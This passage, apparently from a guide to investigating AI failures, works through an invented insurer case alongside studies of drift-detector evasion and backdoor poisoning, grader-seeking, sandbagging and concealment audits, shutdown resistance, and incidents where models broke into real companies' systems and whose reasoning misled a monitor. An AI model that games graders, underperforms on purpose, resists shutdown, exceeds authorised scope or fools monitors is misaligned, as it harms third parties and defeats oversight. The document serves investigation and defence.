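Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, the estimate was worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed. The investigator therefore has to establish the source of the shift separately, from records of the pipeline. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes diagrams of how data pass from the outside world through a system, because engineers now do much of this tracing by hand.

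The insurer could ask the hospitals for a random sample of original files and compare them with what the system received. If the originals are complete and the system's copies stop at page ten, the fault is in the document reader. If both contain the new discharge form, the change came from the hospitals.

### The University of Michigan's sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI system that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems made the model, which many other hospitals also used. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, attributes the decision to false alerts caused by COVID-19. The pandemic changed who was in hospital and made feverish patients less likely to have bacterial sepsis. In statistical terms, P(X) and P(Y|X) both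 shifted. One co-author chairs the committee that made the decision, so this is partly the hospital's own account.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and at hospitals in three other health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

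| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The percentage of patients who triggered an alert rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But losing 3,525 patients who would never have triggered an alert would alone have raised the percentage to only 14%. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from changes in the patients who were there.

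Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. Some of the extra alerts may have been accurate warnings about very sick patients, and the researchers note that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a busy ward. The counts support the claim that conditions changed, but they don't show that the model became less accurate.

The model also had faults that did not depend on the pandemic. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% using only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect the doctors' suspicions, which is closer to a specification error than to world change. A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*,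 found that the second version still produced many alerts, only a small share of which were correct, and that its performance varied widely between institutions. COVID-19 may explain why Michigan switched the system off that April, but not all of the model's false alarms.

Most shifts are more gradual than those caused by a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have originally. Staff might never notice such a gradual decline, and an investigator would have no single date to look for.

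### Attacks that pass for drift or escape detection

An attacker can imitate a changing world. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes an attack on systems that retrain themselves when they detect drift. The attacker submits unusual data during a quiet period, the detector raises a false alarm, and the system then learns from the attacker's examples. A fraudster could attack the insurer in a similar way by submitting several hundred invented storm claims. A drift test would correctly show a statistically significant change in the claims, even though the new claims were invented. To rule this out, the investigator needs evidence that the claimants don't control, such as weather records and hospital admissions.

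Attackers may instead try to avoid setting off a detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this on a classifier that separates malware from harmless programs. A drift detector ranked new programs by how unlike the training data they were, and a human analyst checked the 500 most unusual. To succeed, malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500.

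The attacker in the experiment knew only 10% of the training data and used it to build a substitute model, then used that model to search for a single set of changes that would disguise any malware without breaking it. In the Bodmas dataset, only 17 of the 2,381 features were safe to change. Against the classifier alone, small changes to those features disguised 77.7% of the malware, and changes three times as large disguised all of it.

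Adding the drift detector made the attacker's task harder. A detector called CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of the nearest known class. With CADE in place, larger changes to the malware could reduce the attacker's overall success because they made it look unlike anything in the training data. On a second dataset, of Android apps, altering 100 features instead of 50 fooled the classifier slightly more often (74.3% against 72.1%) but lowered the overall success rate.

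A second detector, Transcendent, evaluates a program partly by its distance from the boundary between malware and harmless programs, so malware pushed far into the harmless side can look typical. Attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the features of an ordinary classifier than when it used a model trained to keep the two classes apart.

Yang and colleagues also added harmless programs with a hidden trigger to the retraining data. On Bodmas, 100 of these programs were enough to get all malware carrying the trigger past the classifier. Adding more could make the attack easier to detect, because the models behind the detectors learned to treat the trigger as unusual. In one setup, raising the number from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average anomaly score.

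An insurer that checks only its strangest claims has the same gap, although numbers from malware may not apply to claim files. A careful attacker will try to make each fraudulent claim look ordinary. A random sample is harder to evade because the attacker can't predict which claims a person will check.

A monitor can miss a change because of how it divides up time. Suppose it compares each week's claims with the previous week's, and somebody alters the claims every Monday. Once the alterations start, every week contains one altered Monday, so the weeks look alike. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that a monitor comparing two adjacent periods of equal length can't detect a pattern that repeats with exactly that length. They built such a pattern and ran it 500 times. In 80% of the runs, the lowest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39, far too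 high to raise an alarm. A monitor that compared new data with everything before it detected the same pattern. Investigators can miss fewer of these changes by combining several comparisons, such as this week against last week and against the spring.

### When the system changes its own world

A deployed system can also cause the shift that harms its performance. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people whom its model rates as risky. The higher payments make them more likely to default, so the prediction helps make itself true. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named this effect and pointed out that it can look like ordinary drift to whoever runs the model.

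People may also adapt to the system on purpose. If hospitals notice that the insurer's system pays claims containing the phrase "medically necessary", they may put it in every file. The phrase then stops distinguishing strong claims from weak ones, and P(Y|X) changes. A hospital is adapting if it describes genuine reasons more clearly, but inventing reasons is tampering because it gives the system false inputs.

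Staff who work with a system can also change. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms became worse at spotting disease themselves. If the insurer's reviewers had also come to rely too heavily on the system, their rechecks would miss some wrongful denials, and the true error rate would be higher than 11%.

To test whether the system itself caused the shift, the investigator can compare claims it handled with similar claims it did not, such as those the same hospitals sent to another insurer. If the wording changed in both groups, the cause is probably outside the system. If it changed only in the claims the system handled, the hospitals were probably responding to the system. The comparison is weaker if both insurers use similar software.

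The distinction affects the remedy. Retraining on recent data is a common response to drift, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how it can become a loop in which the new model changes people's behaviour again and the company has to retrain again. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that in most real cases the system influences the data while the world also changes independently. The insurer did not cause the storms, but the hospitals may have learned from its system how to write their claims.

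## Testing whether the system was given the wrong objective

The change in the mix of claims leaves about 262 of the insurer's 600 extra denials unexplained. At the start of the summer, the insurer also told its system to deny any claim missing a supporting document. That instruction could be a specification error, but an investigator has to show that it was wrong and that it caused some of the denials.

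### Four parts of a specification

Different people often write the parts of a specification, so one part can be wrong while the rest are sound.

| Part | What it contains | A possible error at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | What the organisation wants the system to do | A target for savings, with no limit on wrongful denials |
| Training signal | The examples and scores that shaped the model | Higher scores for confident letters than for correct ones |
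| Operating instructions | The system prompt and other standing orders | An order to deny every incomplete claim |
| Stated limits of use | The tasks and conditions that the approval covers | Approval for storm claims that nobody had tested |

Comparing the parts can show where an error began. If the insurer's written policy lets staff pay a claim when only a minor form is missing, the requirement was sound and the error began with the system prompt. If the policy demands the form, the prompt accurately repeated a bad rule, and rewriting only the prompt would leave staff applying the same rule.

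To check the limits of use, the investigator compares what the approval allowed with what staff did. If the approval covered only routine claims and someone sent the system storm claims anyway, the limit was right and the staff ignored it.

### A wrong objective or a badly learned one

A system can also do harm when its makers gave it the right objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, running to the right looked like correct play, and the agent learned to do that instead. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model given the right objective learns a different one that does equally well in training.

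| Evidence | Wrong objective | Right objective, learned wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the harmful output, compared with the correct one | Higher, or no lower | Lower |
| Behaviour on cases like the training data | Often harmful already | Usually acceptable |
| Likely remedy | Change the measure | Train on cases where the two goals differ |

Goal misgeneralisation is not strictly a specification error, because the system was given the right objective. The training data may still have been too narrow, as with the insurer's old discharge forms.

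### Scoring the harm on the system's own measure

The investigator begins by scoring each harmful output on the measure the makers trained or instructed the system to satisfy. The investigator also scores the correct output for the same input, because either score means little without the other.

Suppose another insurer trained a claims model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each denial scored one point for every $100 the company kept, minus 30 points if the patient appealed and won. Paying a claim scored zero. One in ten wrongly denied patients appealed and won, so the average penalty for a wrongful denial was 3 points.

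| Valid claim | Points for money kept | Average penalty | Score for denying | Score for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 of physiotherapy | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| $300 scan | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 prescription | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Wrongly denying the physiotherapy scores 9 points more than paying for it, so training would have encouraged the denial. The fault is in the measure, which penalises a wrongful denial only if the patient appeals. For a $1,200 claim, 40% of patients would have to win an appeal before denying stopped being worthwhile.

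Given these scores, wrongful denials should be concentrated among claims above $300 if this measure caused the harm. If the model wrongly denied $100 claims just as often, the investigator would need a further explanation.

Suppose the model had instead earned one point whenever expert reviewers agreed with its decision. Every wrongful denial would score 0 and every correct payment 1. If the harmful output scores low, the system failed to meet a sound objective. The score doesn't identify the cause, which could be goal misgeneralisation, an attack, a malfunction or an ordinary mistake.

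A high score doesn't prove a specification error either, because the measure must also have influenced the system. The original insurer began judging its system by money saved per claim, and every wrongful denial scores well on that measure. But if nobody trained the model on that measure or used it to choose the new prompt, it can't have changed any decisions.

The model did receive the instruction about missing documents. If that instruction caused all 262 unexplained denials, at least 262 of the wrongly denied files should lack a document.

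### Older inputs and earlier versions of the model

The next step is to test whether the behaviour occurs on inputs from before the system went into use. The insurer could run the summer prompt on the spring claims, with the retrieval store as it was in the spring. If the instruction caused the whole rise in errors within each type of claim, the error rate should be about 7.25%, calculated by applying the summer error rate for each type to the spring mix of claims. If it caused none of the rise, the rate should stay near 5%. The spring files use the old discharge form and the spring store lacks the planted page, so neither the new form nor the planted page could cause a difference.

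If the harm appears only on newer inputs, a changed world or goal misgeneralisation becomes more likely. If it appears on the old inputs too, the investigator should ask why testing before launch missed it.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can run the same inputs through each one to find when a behaviour appeared. They can then look for changes to the data or the scoring at about that time.

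A model may learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, instead of the developer's goal. Ordinary scoring can't detect this because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's goal. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints to study this problem.

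To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what the grader rewards. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

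| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the version of o3 that customers used. The insurer also can't use this method, because it doesn't have permission to train copies of the model.

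Finally, a developer can retrain the model without the suspected signal and change nothing else. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that signal. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a developer may prefer to fix several things at once.

### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI carried out most of these tests on a harmless fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was especially common when users chose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

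Engineers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures, which nobody had intended.

This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting. The engineers tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread, probably helped by the reuse of the model's own outputs as training examples. A bad reward signal can therefore cause harm even in cases where it was never applied.

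The evidence from removing the reward signal is weaker because OpenAI made several changes together. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline would not show which change caused it. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in its coding tool.

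### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

The flattering version of GPT-4o had more serious effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

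OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the written requirement was not at fault. The main suspected cause is the training signal, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

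OpenAI's standard evaluations before release found no problems, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that feedback. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

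OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the company published a few days before the longer account, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account also mentions changes to memory and fresher data, and calls its explanation an "early assessment". Its evidence for the cause is limited:

| Test | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Score flattering answers on the new reward | User ratings can favour agreeable answers, but no scores |
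| Follow the behaviour through training checkpoints | No results |
| Retrain without the new reward | No results |
| Restore the previous version | More balanced answers |

Restoring the previous version undid every change at once, so it points to the update as a whole rather than any one part. The prompt change doesn't identify the cause either, since an instruction can suppress behavior that came from training. User ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI's accounts don't show how much, or whether the update would have been safe without them.

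The way people used ChatGPT may have contributed too. OpenAI said that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery is more dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when they are planning a holiday.

### When instructions conflict

An objective can also be wrong because two instructions conflict and nobody has said which takes priority. The resulting behaviour may look as if the system has a motive of its own. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated reports that AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and described the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

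The team used a version of a test from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. A model had to run a command repeatedly to receive maths problems, and submit all its answers at the end. After the third problem, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Obeying meant never submitting the answers. The team counted a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if the model ran the command at once:

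| Condition | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

This strict count makes the original behaviour look worse than counting sabotage alone would, because a run also failed if the model first tried to submit its answers early or save its work. The clearest instructions also told the model to keep running the command, because it had sometimes stopped altogether, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown.

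Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. The same clarified instructions eliminated the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs for each model, so it is less likely that the wording worked only by luck on one model.

The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on. If resistance requires both a conflict and such a preference, removing the conflict will stop it, just as removing the planted page stops a denial that requires two causes. A commenter on the study argued that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown helps them finish tasks, but given more weight to explicit instructions. One reply was that wanting to finish this particular task explains the results without any general drive to survive. The experiment can't fully settle this, because the two explanations predict nearly the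 same results.

Palisade's clarified instructions reduced shutdown resistance but did not eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. An investigator should therefore test instructions in the place where the system received them.

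A model's reasoning can suggest which instructions to test, but it may not identify the cause. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company involved in mass surveillance, and the model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material lowered the rate to 35%, a bigger drop than any other single change produced, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several reasons together.

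The insurer's prompt could contain a similar conflict if it includes instructions both to follow the policy and to deny incomplete claims. The policy may allow payment when the minor form is missing, and the system has no rule for which instruction takes priority.

### Searching for an unknown objective

These tests start from a suspected score or instruction, but sometimes nobody knows what a model has learned to pursue. Researchers use auditing games to study how well auditors can find out. One team trains a hidden objective into a model, and another team tries to discover it.

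In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents played the same game, searching the training data and using tools to interpret the model's internal calculations were key to winning. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas and succeeded in only 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

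Success is much rarer without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which a single hidden motive made a model do dozens of odd things, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. With older tools, auditors who lacked the training data found the motive less than 3% of the time. A new tool that translates the model's internal calculations into text raised this to 12% to 15%. The tool sometimes invents details, so its output is a lead for the investigator to check.

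Access to a model's internals does not always help, however. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the models' internals, by using another model to write many openings for the model being tested to continue.

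How a model was trained also affected the results. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training in concealment. Each run allowed ten guesses, so an investigator who has to name one objective would probably do worse.

Some of the failures may have come from the test models themselves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. To count, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did.

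*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test closer to the insurer's problem, in which an AI auditor looked for biases planted in models that do clinical reasoning. All three methods that used the models' internals helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

Concealment may explain much of the difference between audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported that a researcher working with an AI auditor correctly classified five models in under two hours. Three of the models sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. The AI auditor's own report identified only one of the three. The auditor had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and averaging across them obscured the clearest evidence until the researcher read the most suspicious ones.

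A harder game had the opposite result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The opposing team had trained these models to imitate a weaker one, and had given normal models odd habits as decoys. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. An audit that finds no hidden objective is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and an audit may also report one that doesn't exist.

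### Is every failure a specification error in hindsight?

If every missing rule that could have prevented the harm counted as a specification error, tests of the objective would always find one. A vague description of the objective makes this worse. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor tried to identify models' hidden habits without a list of candidates. Its main false lead was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. Similarly, "the system put savings first" could describe most insurers' systems after most wrongful denials.

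An investigator can avoid this by naming the sentence, score or limit that was wrong and showing that the harmful output satisfied it at least as well as the correct output would have. An order to deny incomplete claims passes this test if the wrongly denied files were incomplete. A missing rule about new discharge forms fails it, because no instruction favoured overlooking the surgeon's reasons.

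It also helps if the standard for judging the output existed before the harm. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. In the insurer's case, the policy in force that summer determines which denials were wrongful, even if the insurer later changed its rules.

The explanation should also predict something the investigator has not yet checked. In the invented reward example, it predicts more wrongful denials among expensive claims than among cheap ones. Google DeepMind did a similar check when it tried the instructions it had written for Gemini on OpenAI's models.

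A drawback of this standard is that an investigator can find few errors in the instructions of an organisation that writes little down. If the insurer never said how many wrongful denials it would tolerate, the investigator has no written limit to fault, but the lack of one may still have let the harm continue all summer. The investigator can record the missing limit as a contributing factor without claiming that the system followed a bad instruction.

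## Replaying the incident under altered conditions

The insurer's new instruction is now the main suspected cause of the extra wrongful denials that the change in the mix of claims does not explain. But the planted page was in the retrieval store for part of the same summer, and the hospitals had switched to a new discharge form. The logs can show that all three were present, but not which of them changed any decisions. To find out, an investigator can replay the incident by running a preserved version of the system on recorded inputs, changing one condition at a time and measuring how often the wrongful denials recur.

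### Setting up a replay

A replay takes five steps:

1. Restore a preserved version of the system, including its prompt, settings, tools and retrieval store, and check it against the recorded hashes.
2. Cut its tools off from the outside world. The insurer's agent can release payments and send letters, so each tool needs a stand-in that returns the response recorded at the time.
3. Run the recorded inputs unchanged.
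4. Change one condition and run the same inputs again.
5. Do the same for the other suspects, and then for combinations of them.

Replaying the incident with nothing changed tests whether the copy is accurate. If the harm does not recur at roughly its original rate, the copy lacks some condition that mattered, and comparisons with it mean little. For example, a replay on a healthy server would not have reproduced the routing error that affected Claude in 2025.

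The stand-in tools are often a weak point. Once the investigator changes a condition, the agent may request a record that it didn't request in the original run, so the tools have no recorded response to return. A person or another model has to invent one, and an unrealistic response can itself change what the agent does next.

### The insurer's four runs

The insurer kept the approved version and the running version, along with 10,000 archived claims from the spring and 10,000 incident claims from the summer. Running each version on each set of claims gives four rates of wrongful denial:

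| | Archived claims | Incident claims | Added by the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Running version | 7.25% | 11% | 3.75 points |
| Added by the version | 2.25 points | 3 points | |

The running version wrongly denies more of the archived claims than the approved version does. Those claims date from before the storms and the new discharge form, so that part of the rise must come from a change in the system.

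The approved version's error rate rises from 5% to 8% on the incident claims, so the insurer would have had about 300 extra wrongful denials even if nobody had changed the system. Dividing the increase by type of claim gave the same 8%, but that calculation assumed storm claims were as hard to judge in the summer as in the spring. The replay doesn't need that assumption because it runs the approved version on the actual summer files. If the new discharge form had often caused errors, the approved version's error rate would probably have been above 8%.

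The running version differs from the approved one in two ways, the new instruction and the planted page, so the investigator also tries each of them alone. Suppose the error rates on the archived claims are:

| | Without the planted page | With the planted page |
|---|---|---|
| Old instruction | 5% | 5% |
| New instruction | 7.25% | 7.25% |

The instruction accounts for the whole rise in the denial rate on these claims. The page could still have caused a few denials like the knee patient's, because a handful among 10,000 claims would barely change the rate. To find out whether it caused that patient's denial, the investigator has to replay that claim many times under all four conditions.

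The result points to a specification error because managers at the insurer approved the instruction, but the replay would have produced the same rates if an intruder had written it. The replay also cannot be used to distinguish genuine storm claims from invented ones, since the approved version might do equally badly on both.

### Where the last 0.75 points come from

The new claims alone add 3 points and the new version alone adds 2.25, so 0.75 of the 6-point rise again comes from the two acting together. In the replay, this remainder comes from the instruction, which raises the error rate by 2 points on routine claims (from 4% to 6%) and by 4.5 points on storm claims (from 14% to 18.5%), perhaps because people who have fled a flood are more likely to be missing a document. Storm claims also grew by 30 points as a share of the total, and the instruction's effect is 2.5 points larger on them,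 which accounts for the remainder (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75).

About 75 denials therefore needed both causes. They would not have happened if the insurer had kept the old instruction or if the storms had not come. An investigator can report them as a joint effect instead of attributing them to a single cause.

A remainder this small could also be due to chance. If the investigator treats the four rates as separate samples of 10,000 claims, the 95% range for the joint effect runs from about −0.3 to 1.8 points, which includes zero. But both versions decided the same claims, so the investigator can compare their decisions claim by claim. If the new version turned some payments into wrongful denials but never the reverse, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 1.2 points. Randomness in the model's answers would widen it somewhat.

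### How many runs are enough

The same model can decide the same claim differently across runs, so a replay result has to be a rate. If the system pays the knee patient's claim in a single replay, the investigator has learned only that it does not deny the claim every time.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a behaviour has a true rate of r, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ:

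| True rate | Chance of missing it in 200 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.01% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | about 300 |
| 0.3% | 55% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | about 3,000 |

As a rule of thumb, if a behaviour does not appear in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 200 clean runs, an investigator can say with 95% confidence only that the behaviour occurs less than about 1.5% of the time. Even a rate of 0.3%, well within that limit, would affect about 30 patients a quarter if there were 10,000 claims in that period.

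Comparing two rates usually takes more runs than spotting a behaviour once. The insurer would need about 1,800 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 7.25% from one of 5%. It would need fewer if it compared the decisions claim by claim.

The runs also have to cover the right range of cases. Replaying one patient's claim 10,000 times gives a precise rate for that patient and almost no information about anyone else.

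### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

In 2026, Anthropic replayed real incidents involving its Claude models, and the results helped to overturn its first explanation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes how models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

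| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name, and copied and altered its users' data | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

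Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs it. The company thought the main cause was a malfunction in the test environment, and that the models had behaved much as one might expect after being told something false about where they were. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing the internet as part of the simulation, but it warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

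A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two failures in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July judgement. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

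The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic maintains that none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment. But the direct cause of the harm was how the models behaved once the open connection let them online, and the evidence for this comes from four methods.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before each action, and an investigator can read that reasoning alongside the record of the model's actions. This was Anthropic's main method, but models do not always write down everything that affects their decisions.

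The company tested how much the surrounding context had influenced Mythos 5's reasoning. It showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described its surroundings as real after only about 1% of its actions. It had described them as simulated after 72% and had not said either way after the other 27%.

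The model could evidently recognise the signs, but the gap of 78 points probably overstates its bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the original model had to raise the matter unprompted. The copies also had not read the prompt with the false statement that there was no internet access. It was reasonable for the original model to give that statement some weight.

The internal research model did consider whether the internet was real, and it labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real. Fresh copies labelled 66% of the same evidence as real. This comparison is fairer because the original model was also considering the question at the time.

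Written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

### Asking follow-up questions

Researchers can also cut a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question from a person and collect many answers. Each answer is still output to analyse rather than testimony, but the pattern across hundreds can be informative.

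Anthropic asked Mythos 5 throughout the run whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was roughly 15%, and it was near zero when the package was published. Nothing the model found in between justified its growing confidence that real systems were safe. The figure then jumped to about 40% after compaction shortened the text in the context window, so the answers depended partly on how much of its own earlier reasoning the model could see.

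The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. This difference is a reason to doubt its ordinary answers, though it doesn't establish which set of answers was accurate.

When asked whether it had authorisation to access the company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered every time that it had no such permission. The follow-up question strongly hinted at the right answer, so these responses are weak evidence of how the model would have answered without the hint.

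### Resampling edited transcripts

Resampling is the closest of the four methods to the insurer's replay. The researcher cuts the transcript just before an important action, edits one earlier detail, and lets the model continue many times from both the edited and unedited versions. Another model grades whether each continuation includes the action. If the action is sufficiently more or less common in the edited runs, that is evidence that the detail affected the behaviour.

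If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop more often. Anthropic added such signs when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of runs in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

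A blunter edit did stop the model from continuing with its original plan. When one line stated outright that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model abandoned the plan in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. Its beliefs about its surroundings therefore affected its actions, but it held back only when it was nearly certain they were real, which fits recklessness better than an honest mistake.

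The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect faded within a few turns, a turn being one round of reasoning and action:

| Turns between the reminder and the test | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects the model kept going partly because it had already started. The company found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An investigator who tests a rule only by placing it at the end of the context will overestimate how well it would have worked in a run of a thousand actions.

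Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation, because its reasoning had said all along that the company was real. The researchers tried one edit that made the company look more real and two that made the lack of permission clearer:

| Edit | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record of a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
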